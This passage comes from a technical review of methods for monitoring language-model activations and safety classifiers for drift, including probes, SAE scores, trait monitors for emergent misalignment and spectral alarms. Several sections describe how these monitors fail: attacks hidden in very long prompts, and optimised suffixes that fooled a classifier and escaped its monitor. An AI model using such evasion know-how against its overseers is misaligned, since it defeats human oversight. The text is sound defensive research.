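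Longer coding sessions may be less stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long sessions as coding agents and found substantial drift in some of them. It measured the models' behaviour rather than their activations, so it doesn't show whether the Assistant Axis would have detected the drift.

Projecting activations onto a named direction has practical advantages over tracking a subspace. In a model of width 4,096, the projection takes 4,096 multiply-adds per token, about 1% of what a tracker with 32 directions needs. It requires no estimated basis, so the operator can average it over a single reply without waiting for a tracker to settle. It also changes when the mean activation moves along the direction, a shift that leaves the centred subspace unchanged. Because the direction has a known meaning, the result also helps the operator decide what to do.

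If a response's projection fell below a typical value for the assistant, Lu and colleagues raised it to that value at several layers. This reduced harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get around safety training) by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall benchmark performance. They also suggest using the projection to monitor deployed models.

The monitor misses any movement at right angles to the axis. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. Across roles, the correlation between distance from the assistant and later harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Adding more named directions, like the traits that Nghiem and colleagues follow during fine-tuning, would cover more kinds of drift, but someone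 would still have to think of each one beforehand.

A named direction can also change meaning, as the factuality direction did. The intervention results suggest that the Assistant Axis kept its meaning in the situations Lu and colleagues tested. An operator would still need to check this in other kinds of conversation, and a steady projection onto the axis can't show that its meaning has stayed the same.

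### Few independent vectors

A single conversation also gives a subspace tracker very little data. The centred covariance of a 200-token reply has at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues, so in a model of width 4,096 the reply's activations have no variance in nearly 3,900 directions. Fifteen replies of that length provide 3,000 activations, but these depend strongly on one another.

Suppose the correlation between neighbouring activations is 0.9 along every direction and falls to 0.81 at a distance of two tokens, 0.73 at three, and so on. For Gaussian data, n such activations estimate a covariance about as well as

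n(1 − 0.9²)/(1 + 0.9²)

independent ones. For n = 3,000, this is about 315. In the earlier example with 32 strong directions of variance 1.01 and a background of 0.01, principal components computed from 3,000 independent vectors would be about 7° away from the true subspace. With 315, the error would be about 20°, even though nothing had changed.

Real activations don't follow such a simple pattern. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that SAE features generally stay active over more consecutive tokens in deeper layers, which helps explain why activations there remain similar over longer distances. In a related theoretical result, *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that weakly correlated examples are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones for a simplified model that learns from examples in its prompt.

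More tokens from the same conversation solve only part of the problem, because some of the variance in the reference data comes from differences between conversations. In the earlier example of three axes with variances 9, 4 and 1, if 8.5 of the 9 units on axis 1 come from differences in topic, a conversation that stays on one topic has variances of only 0.5, 4 and 1. Its active subspace is the plane of axes 2 and 3, while the reference subspace is the plane of axes 1 and 2, so one principal angle is 90° however long the conversation lasts. To avoid this false alarm, the operator would have to compare the conversation with other single conversations of similar length, not with a pool of many.

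Removing the dependence between activations before tracking could also remove the change that the tracker is meant to detect. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder that they treat as uncorrelated over time. A tracker that used only the remainder would have more nearly independent data, but it would lose the predictable part, which carries the slowly changing context. That context probably includes the role the model has adopted.

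## Changes in user inputs while the model stays the same

A drift alarm would be most valuable when the weights stay fixed but users start sending different prompts. Rescoring stored prompts can't detect this change, and the new prompts arrive without labels. But inputs change constantly, so an alarm is useful only if it responds to the changes that degrade a tool's performance and ignores the rest.

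### Long prompts and Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then hid harmful requests in long prompts made of whole code repositories. Similarly built benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

An attention probe, one of the types in the table, averages the token scores using a learned weight for each token. The thresholds came only from short prompts.

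| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |

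The mean-score probe missed nearly every long attack because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 500 tokens, each scoring 5 points above ordinary code. On its own, the request has a mean score 5 points above ordinary code. In a 900,000-token prompt of otherwise ordinary code, it raises the mean by only 5 × 500/900,000 ≈ 0.003 points.

Taking the highest score instead of the mean avoids the dilution but makes false positives more likely on long prompts. If one benign window in 10 million exceeds the threshold and windows are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false positive, while a 900,000-token prompt has about a 9% chance. One probe that used maximum scores flagged 82% of the long benign prompts.

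The two linear probes use the same weights, trained for the mean, and differ only in that one combines token scores with a moving average. The learned direction therefore still picked out the harmful tokens in long prompts, but taking the mean diluted their scores. Refitting the direction on current activations, the usual remedy after a rotation alarm, would not have addressed this.

Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with 10-token windows for their further experiments. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations for those prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. They also tried having Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the prompts on which the probe was uncertain. When Gemini handled about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

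Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to detect, even though the training data included such conversations. The moving-average probe missed 5.4% of them, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the classifier, missed 13.5% of the attacks.

Nobody measured principal angles in this experiment, but a rotation alarm would probably have fired. The long prompts were mostly code, and Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises with position in a text. The alarm would have been correct for the mean-score probe and false for the probe with 10-token windows. An operator could also have anticipated the problem by counting tokens, which would have shown that prompts were getting longer.

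### Harmless and harmful drift in a wireless model

The most direct comparison of activation drift with errors comes from radio engineering. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, simulated a base station that uses a small neural network to estimate how radio channels distort signals. The network is not a language model, but it raises the same question of whether a change in activations means that a frozen system has become less accurate.

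The network learns about a channel from pilots, which are symbols that the receiver knows in advance. To estimate its error without knowing the true channel, the monitor withholds a quarter of the pilots, has the network predict the channel there, and computes

estimated error = average squared difference between prediction and observation − noise variance.

If the average squared difference is 0.30 and noise alone accounts for 0.25, the estimated error is 0.05. The pilots used for scoring must be withheld from the estimator, because otherwise one that merely copied its noisy inputs would appear perfect. When Darabi and colleagues scored estimators on pilots the estimators had already used, the check favoured a conventional method in 129 of 130 conditions, although the neural network was better in 39 of those.

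They compared this monitor with detectors of drift in the activations and in the inputs, all set to a 5% false alarm rate on one standard channel. In the table, a condition counts as harmful if the network's error is at least 1.5 times its error on that channel, and harmless if it is at most 1.2 times.

| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in harmless windows | Harmless windows, averaging five at a time |
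|---|---|---|---|
| Error on withheld pilots | 82% | 9% | 8% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% | 60% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% | 53% |

The activation-drift detector flagged 59% of the windows from one type of channel that was absent from training, even though the error on that channel stayed between 0.99 and 1.09 times the baseline. When the user's device moved at 60 km/h, the error rose to as much as 2.7 times the baseline, but the detector missed the increase.

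Averaging over five windows made the drift detectors worse on harmless conditions. As with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on probe scores, more data makes small differences easier to detect, whether or not they matter. The withheld-pilot monitor improved with averaging and caught 96% of harmful windows.

Because of these errors, when a monitor used activation drift to choose an estimator, the estimation error was up to 21.3 decibels above that of the better estimator, a factor of about 135. When the monitor used the withheld pilots, the difference stayed below 1.3 decibels, a factor of 1.35.

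Darabi and colleagues report no principal angles, and their network has only 750,000 parameters, so their exact rates are weak evidence of how a subspace tracker would perform on a language model. Their approach does carry over to SAEs, because the operator has both the activation and its reconstruction and can measure the reconstruction error without labels. A probe's error can't be measured this way, since live prompts don't come with the correct answers.

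Even a direct measure of error can be a poor guide to decoding performance. When channels switched during the simulation, choosing the estimator with the lower pilot error led to decoding failures in 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% for always using the conventional method. The network's errors were smaller overall but lay in a direction to which the receiver was especially sensitive.

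### Signs of unusual inputs in language models

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used SAEs to measure how unusual an input is for a language model. Their energy score for an activation x is

F(x) = ‖x − Wz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where Wz is the SAE's reconstruction, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. The first term is high when the SAE reconstructs the activation badly. The second is high when rare features are strongly active: a feature found on 1% of examples has a weight of log 99 = 4.6, and one found on half of them has a weight of zero.

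To ensure that some inputs were unfamiliar, Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter model on children's stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. With a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. The energy score separated clean from misspelled text with an AUROC of 0.815 when 20% of words had typos and 0.999 when 80% did. Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure that divides the deviation along each principal component by the standard deviation along that component, had AUROCs of 0.762 and 0.982.

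The connection with accuracy is less clear. Typos in 5% of words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose with the typo rate. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions found in the training data, typos in 75% of words lowered accuracy only from 53.7% to 46.3%. Part of the first drop may therefore have come from typos disrupting the model's recall of memorised questions.

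The number of features and the accuracy also changed together across typo rates, but this doesn't show that the score can identify which questions a model will get wrong. In a related test, a classifier based on extra active features distinguished successful from failed jailbreaks with a modest 67.8% accuracy.

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite effect. They took the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt and measured the share of its squared length in its largest 5% or 10% of coordinates. This share was higher for harder mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions with more wrong options, and texts that contradicted what the model had learned. It also rose as the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

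The two findings are compatible because a vector can have few large coordinates and many active features. In a dictionary of four features with directions ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1), the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) has one nonzero coordinate but requires all four features, each with strength 2, while (2, 2, 2, 2) has four equal coordinates but requires only the first feature. The experiments also differ in layer and task, since Suresh and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama's 32 and changed the spelling rather than the difficulty.

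Neither signal measures rotation. In the long-context test, Jin and colleagues found little change in the middle layers, so sparsity would be a poor warning sign for a probe that reads those layers. The effect was clear across whole datasets but noisy for individual prompts. Harder questions also don't necessarily make a probe less accurate. If students start asking Gemini for help with difficult homework, the activations may become sparser while a cyberattack probe works as well as before.

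### Monitoring classifier scores

An operator could also monitor the outputs of the tool that needs protection instead of the activations. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this for four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number of earlier benign scores. Leong set each alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 benign streams.

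Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased attacks, attacks written in Singlish, or public jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching benign stream. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The average delay varied by classifier and type of change, from 23.5 prompts for a small classifier on public jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard 3 on Singlish attacks.

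These delays are short partly because the change was abrupt and complete. In a simulation where only a small share of prompts shifted, the same kind of monitor detected at least 80% of the changes only when that share was at least 20%. A CUSUM detected a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts.

The monitor raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt benign streams, depending on the classifier. At that rate, a service with a million prompts a day would get about 40 to 190 false alarms daily. The true rate would be higher, because the monitor could not raise an alarm during the first 200 or 400 prompts of each stream. The false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on benign traffic from a mixture of sources, unless Leong recalibrated the threshold on similar traffic.

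Leong points out that the test measures changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. The prompts were benign before the change and mostly harmful after it, so even a perfect classifier would have caused an alarm. An operator might well want to know about a wave of attacks, but the alarm isn't evidence that the classifier needs retraining.

The monitor did badly on attacks that fooled the classifier it monitored. Leong took 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to make the DeBERTa classifier score them as safe. Most of their scores looked like those of ordinary benign prompts, and the monitor detected them in only 2 of 40 runs. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores, and the monitor detected them in 14 of 40 runs when applied to that classifier. This result is only an illustration, because 22 prompts are too few to estimate how often such attacks escape detection.

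### Comparing batches of hidden states

The best reason to monitor activations as well as scores is that prompts with the same score can have different activations. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether the hidden states of each batch of incoming prompts come from the same distribution as those of attack-free traffic. The method adapts to the data, so nobody has to specify in advance what an attack looks like. It also returns the features that account for the difference.

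The method detected a set of Llama 3 jailbreaks significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. The features divided both the jailbreaks and benign prompts into direct requests and requests with an elaborate set-up. A test sensitive to this difference might therefore also respond to a harmless rise in elaborate prompts, even if it were calibrated on older traffic.

Attacks are usually a small fraction of all prompts, which is a serious problem for a subspace tracker. Suppose 1% of prompts are attacks and their activations lie 3 standard deviations from the benign average along some direction. The attacks raise the variance along that direction by

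0.01 × 0.99 × 3² = 0.09,

or 9% of its original value. If the direction is a principal component outside the active subspace, the subspace doesn't turn at all unless this small increase lifts the direction above the weakest one being tracked. A two-sample test can use other differences, such as a cluster of unusual prompts, without waiting for them to dominate the variance.

Searching for differences in thousands of dimensions can turn up differences that aren't real. Leong randomly divided benign activations from one classifier into groups of 300 and 200, then trained a logistic regression to tell them apart. With 768 coordinates per activation, the regression was 94% accurate on the examples used to fit it, although no real difference existed. On held-out examples, its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. A batch test therefore needs held-out data or a careful calibration of how large a difference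 can arise by chance.

### Alarms based on disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method designed to raise an alarm when accuracy falls rather than whenever inputs change. D3M relies on the fact that many slightly different classifiers can usually fit the same finite set of labelled examples. If these classifiers start to disagree on new inputs, the training data probably don't determine the right answers for those inputs.

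D3M works in three steps:

1. Train the classifier with a Bayesian final layer, which outputs a distribution over scores instead of a single score.
2. Draw many batches from held-out data. In each batch, sample K sets of predictions, compare them with the classifier's usual predictions, and record the highest rate of disagreement.
3. During use, compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raise an alarm if it exceeds a high quantile of the recorded values.

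The calibration and monitoring steps need no labels, and the operator doesn't have to keep the training data after training.

A linear probe is a kind of final layer, so the idea would be easy to apply to one, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on language models. Suppose the plausible weight vectors have mean w and covariance V. The scores for an activation x have mean w·x + b and variance xᵀVx. If the mean score is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a sampled probe gives the prompt a negative score 0.003% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, it does so 16% of the time.

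The variance xᵀVx is large when x extends into directions that the labelled examples covered poorly. New activations in those directions would raise an alarm, but movement in a well-covered direction that the probe ignores would not. D3M could therefore be more selective than a rotation alarm, which treats both kinds of movement alike. It would still raise false alarms when inputs moved into a poorly covered direction unrelated to the correct label.

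Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on images and medical records with a 10% limit on false alarms. With batches of 50 inputs, it detected a harmful change 99% of the time for tissue slides from different hospitals, 74% for a new set of everyday photographs, and 69% for heart-disease records. The heart-disease rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, so an operator could not rely on it. With batches of 10 inputs, the rates were 89%, 40% and 38%, respectively.

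In a test on hospital records, a model trained on data from before 2018 predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years. D3M raised few alarms over this period, and its false-positive rate was lower than that of methods that look for any change in the data. An operator would want few alarms in this case, but D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of shift. If true and false answers swap places, as in the conversations about chakras, the activations may look the same as before, and disagreement would not rise.

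The table compares what these monitors require with what a subspace tracker requires.

| Monitor | Needed before use | Measured during use | What an alarm shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace tracker | Reference activations | Activations at one layer | The main directions of variance have turned |
| SAE energy score | An SAE and its feature frequencies | Activations at one layer | Inputs differ from the SAE's training data |
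| Two-sample test | Attack-free activations | Batches of hidden states | The distribution of activations has changed |
| Score monitor | Benign scores | One score per prompt | The distribution of scores has changed |
| D3M | Labelled training data and unlabelled held-out data | Sampled predictions | Plausible classifiers disagree more often |

A subspace tracker needs no labels, and one tracker can cover every tool at a layer, but these advantages are smaller than they seem. Developers who have trained a probe can use the same labelled examples to fit a Bayesian version of the probe, and if they have an SAE, they can measure its reconstruction error on live traffic instead of using rotation as a substitute.

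## Three alarms built on representation geometry

Three studies from 2026 each built an alarm from a geometric measurement of a language model and checked it against actual damage. All three alarms are meant to detect damage from training or other changes to the model, and they use repeated runs on fixed texts instead of live traffic. None of them measures principal angles. In this section, a false alarm is one raised while the model is still healthy by the study's own criterion.

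### Seven directions and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, can make it give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training loss is a poor indicator of it, and testing behaviour at every checkpoint requires generating and grading many answers.

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that needs less compute, using seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations under the encouraging and discouraging prompts, scaled to length 1.

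At each checkpoint, the monitor runs 115 ordinary prompts and averages their last-token activations. If h is this average, h₀ is the same average before fine-tuning and u is a trait direction, the drift along that trait is

(h − h₀)·u / ‖h₀‖.

The seven results measure how the mean activation moves along fixed directions. If training rotated the activations around an unchanged mean, all seven would be zero. The monitor therefore doesn't measure rotation, the spectrum, or pairwise distances.

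Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They calibrated the monitor on fine-tuning runs on insecure code, jailbroken answers, bad medical advice and harmless school mathematics. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the model's answers to 72 open-ended questions. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, and the alarm sounds if the predicted share exceeds 6%.

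The test used 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences. The table compares the seven traits with other inputs to the same kind of monitor.

| Input | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven principal components of earlier drift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
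| Size of the shift in the mean, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

With the seven traits, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so there were none in the 12 runs that stayed harmless. The predictions also agreed 96.4% of the time with a separate 140-prompt safety test that used different questions and a different grader.

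In each run, Nghiem and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, using either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. On Llama, the safe training moved the seven trait values nearly three quarters as far as the reckless training did. But at the end of training, the monitor gave an alarm in 10 of the 12 reckless runs and in none of the 12 safe runs. The two reckless runs without an alarm were on Qwen, where the misalignment was mildest. The monitor was therefore responding to what the model had learned as well as to how far it had moved.

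### The main axis of drift

Nghiem and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the 48 drift vectors from the ends of the calibration runs. A single axis explained 65.5% of the variance in the first version of the study, from June 2026, and 78.6% in the revised version. Movement along this axis mostly lowers harmlessness and helpfulness and raises power-seeking and confidence. Leaving out any one of the calibration datasets hardly changed the axis.

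Part of this concentration arises because the traits overlap. Honesty and harmlessness, for example, have similar directions, so a shift along one usually shows up in the other. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the real shifts with random ones of the same size, the main axis still explained up to 54.5% of the variance in 95% of trials. The real figure of 78.6% is clearly higher, but the excess is much smaller than it would seem without this comparison.

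Honesty alone is also a better guide to danger than distance along the axis. A random forest that used only distance missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints, while one that used only honesty missed 2.8%, even though honesty's weight on the axis is 0.30. Two Llama runs ended up almost equally far along the axis, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

Subspace trackers may miss dangerous checkpoints because they choose directions by variance. The seven principal components in the table were chosen the same way, and they missed ten times as many dangerous checkpoints as the traits did. The traits' advantage doesn't come just from using seven directions, because in the first version of the study, seven random directions missed 37.4% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 2.2% for the traits.

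The closest measured comparison to a rotation alarm in these runs is the size of the shift in the mean, which also ignores what the movement represents. It missed about a quarter of the dangerous checkpoints. On longer runs with Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. A rotation alarm would probably have the same difficulty telling harmful training from a lot of harmless training, but this is an inference.

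### Where the trait monitor fails

The trait monitor rarely gives advance notice. In the 24 runs where both the danger and the alarm occurred, the alarm came before the danger in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. But the monitor needs no generated answers or grading, so an operator can run it often and run the full behavioural test only after an alarm.

For long runs, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate classifier that also uses the number of training steps and the drift per step. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of any model's Alpaca checkpoints. However, these results are sensitive to the alarm threshold, which was set at a predicted probability of danger of 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and a threshold of 0.6 would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous ones.

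Other changes made the threshold less reliable but had less effect on the ranking. Shire and Kim found the same pattern when they tested probes after model updates. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the system prompts that define the traits, AUROC fell only to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, AUROC was still 0.931, but the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints.

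Calibration also needs examples of dangerous training. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports data from calibration. This left at most three dangerous calibration checkpoints each for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint on these models. Mistral still had 65, and the monitor missed only 1.9% of its dangerous checkpoints.

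The monitor never raised an alarm on a copy of Mistral that was misaligned before the new training began, probably because it measures drift from the starting model and cannot detect that the starting model is itself misaligned. After recalibration on the misaligned model, the monitor flagged everything at a 5% threshold.

### Pairwise distances, CKA and Procrustes distance

*The Geometric Canary*, by Prashant Raju, uses the distances between activations instead of chosen directions. The method runs the same prompts through a model before and after a change. For every pair of prompts, it computes the cosine distance between their activations, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. With 50 prompts, there are 1,225 distances. The drift score is

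1 − ρ,

where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the old and new distances, or the correlation between their ranks. If the closest pairs stay closest and the farthest stay farthest, the drift is zero.

Raju compares this score with two common measures. Let X and Y be matrices with one row per prompt, holding the activations before and after the change, with the mean of each column subtracted. Centred kernel alignment, the CKA score from earlier sections, is in its basic linear form

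CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 when the dot products between all pairs of activations match up to a common scale. Raju uses a version corrected for small samples and reports drift as 1 − CKA.

Procrustes distance first rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures what is left:

min ‖XR − Y‖,

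where R can be any rotation or reflection.

Like CKA and Procrustes distance, the drift score gives zero drift when all activations rotate together, even if the rotation ruins a frozen probe. Such a rotation leaves every length and dot product unchanged, so each cosine distance also stays the same. Raju writes in *Geometric Stability* (2026) that full matrices of cosine distances do not change under rotation. The paper's explanation for its method's success, that it is sensitive to rotation while CKA and Procrustes distance are not, is therefore wrong for the drift score.

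A different measure, the split-feature score, has this sensitivity. It randomly divides the coordinates of one set of activations into two halves, computes the pairwise distances between activations using each half, and correlates the two lists of distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits. A high score means that the two halves give roughly the same distances.

If every activation has the form (a, b, a, b), the first two coordinates and the last two contain the same information, so both pairs give the same distances between activations. Rotating coordinates 1 and 3 by 45° in their plane, and coordinates 2 and 4 in theirs, turns every activation into (√2a, √2b, 0, 0) if both rotations are in the right direction. This preserves the distances between full activations, but the last two coordinates no longer contain any information. In a numerical example, Raju rotated activations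 so that their principal components became the coordinates. The split-feature score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA stayed at 1.000.

Raju's software library, Shesha, keeps the two measures separate. Its *Drift Metrics* documentation page defines drift by comparing the full distance matrices before and after a change. *The Geometric Canary* used the same definition in its drift experiments, so sensitivity to rotation can't explain their results.

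The split-feature score would be a poor substitute for principal angles in any case. Because it averages over random splits, swapping two coordinates leaves its expected value unchanged. In the earlier example with variances 9, 4 and 1, swapping axes 2 and 3 moves the active subspace from the plane of axes 1 and 2 to the plane of axes 1 and 3. One principal angle is then 90°, but the expected score is the same as before the swap.

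### What Raju measured

Raju compared 23 pairs of models from 11 families, with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair was a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The average drift was 25.1% by pairwise distances and 12.9% by CKA. The gap was largest for the Llama models, at 34.0% versus 6.5%, and smallest for BLOOM.

The two percentages measure change on different scales, one based on a rank correlation and the other on a ratio of dot products, so they don't show that the distance score is twice as sensitive. The text format may also have contributed to the drift. Raju applied a chat template wherever a model had one, so many pairs probably compared plain text in the base model with chat-formatted text in its successor.

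Pythia-1B and a version that its developers trained separately on deduplicated data have the second-lowest drift of all 23 pairs, at 10.6%. Separately trained networks can represent similar relations between texts along very different directions, so a low drift score doesn't mean that a frozen probe or SAE would transfer. Raju did not test transfer or measure the angle between the subspaces.

The difference in scales also affects the false-alarm comparison. Raju added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. The table gives average results.

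| Noise level σ | Accuracy lost | Distance drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 20.8% | 17.1% | 31.5% |
| 0.30 | 9.4% | 48.8% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

When all three alarms use a 5% threshold, Procrustes distance triggers at σ = 0.04, long before accuracy drops. With a threshold of about 15%, it would trigger at roughly the same noise level as the distance score does at 5%.

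Raju measured false alarms on language models with artificial LoRA perturbations, counting a case as stable if accuracy fell by less than 1%. In a figure based on 124 cases, Procrustes distance raised false alarms in 38.7% of stable cases and the distance score in 6.5%. The introduction and results section instead give 44% for Procrustes, and the results section gives 7.3% for the distance score. The ratio is about six to one with either pair of figures, but much of it could come from the choice of a common threshold.

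The difference is much smaller when the comparison doesn't depend on one threshold. The AUROC for detecting damage was 0.990 for the distance score, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the distance score had a modest advantage, detecting 90.2% of damaged cases compared with 85.4% for Procrustes distance.

The claim that the distance score warns earlier also needs qualifying. The score crossed 5% before CKA did in 19 of the 26 embedding models and tied with it in the other seven. The test did not involve the passage of time, so "earlier" means at a lower noise level, 0.123 instead of 0.136 on average. A lower threshold for CKA would have closed the gap.

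Raju's noise experiment may also count some alarms as false that would be correct for an operator with frozen tools. The study measured accuracy using logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation, which normally means fitting a new classifier to each set of activations. Unlike a frozen probe, a new classifier can adapt to a rotation, so some cases counted as stable might have broken a frozen probe.

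### Spectral alarms from a shared start

Wang tested whether the spectrum, the list of variances along the principal components, can warn that fine-tuning is damaging a model. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and followed five statistics. One is the effective rank from the earlier discussion of massive activations. If qᵢ is the share of the total variance along component i, it equals

exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ).

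RankMe applies the same formula to the singular values of the activation matrix, which gives weak directions more weight. The monitor used a version that subtracts the mean first. The other statistics are the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance, a measure of how uneven the spectrum is, and the average cosine similarity between tokens. After Wang's normalisation, the average cosine similarity depends only on the total variance.

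All five stay the same when all activations rotate together. In the example with variances 9, 4 and 1, the effective rank is 2.29 both before and after a 90° rotation. If the variances change to 7, 5 and 4 along the same axes, the effective rank rises to 2.92 while every principal angle stays at zero. A spectral alarm can therefore miss a change that triggers a rotation alarm, and vice versa.

Wang first trained the model normally for 300 steps on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. Four branches of 600 steps each then started from the resulting checkpoint, including its optimiser state. One continued normally, one used a learning rate 15 times as high, one trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, and one trained on school mathematics at eight times the normal learning rate. Wang repeated this with three random seeds.

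Because the runs share a start, the split is a real change for the detector to find, and the delay is the number of steps between the split and the alarm. If each run had used its own recipe from the first step, there would be no moment of change, and the test would only show that different kinds of training produce different statistics.

Every 10 steps, Wang computed the statistics on the same 256 held-out texts. Each statistic had one CUSUM for increases and one for decreases, which makes ten tests. If z is the current value in standard deviations from its healthy average, the test for increases is

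S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5),

and the test for decreases uses −z. The averages, standard deviations and thresholds came from the healthy branches of two seeds, and Wang tested the alarm on the third. Each seed took a turn as the test case.

The loss alarm in the table sounded when the loss on the same held-out texts rose three standard deviations above its healthy average.

| Branch | Final held-out loss | First spectral alarm | Loss alarm |
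|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53–2.55 | steps 60, 450 and 460 | none |
| High learning rate | 3.14–3.33 | steps 10–20 | step 10 |
| Repeated examples | 3.95–4.60 | steps 20–30 | steps 20–30 |
| Mathematics | 2.97–2.99 | steps 20–60 | step 10 |

The spectral monitor detected all nine damaged runs quickly, but it also raised a false alarm in all three healthy ones. It was faster than the loss in only one damaged run, by one 10-step interval, tied in two, and was slower in six. The loss is also easy to set up as an alternative, because the next word of each text is the correct answer and no human labels are needed.

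Even a correct detection may not require action. In the mathematics branch, the model's loss on held-out mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10 while its loss on Dolly rose. An operator who wanted a mathematics model might accept this trade-off.

### Why rank rose

In a separate set of 1,000-step runs, training on eight repeated examples raised the held-out loss by 75% compared with healthy training, while the effective rank nearly doubled, from 175 to 329. By contrast, researchers who train vision models often treat a falling rank as a sign of damage, because failing representations in those models tend to collapse onto a few directions.

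The largest eigenvalue, which is the variance along the top direction, fell from 84.8 to 74.5, while the total variance rose from 650 to 820. The top direction's share fell from 13.1% to 9.1%, so more of the variance was in weaker directions. Wang calls this dispersion, but the experiment doesn't show why overfitting to a few examples causes it.

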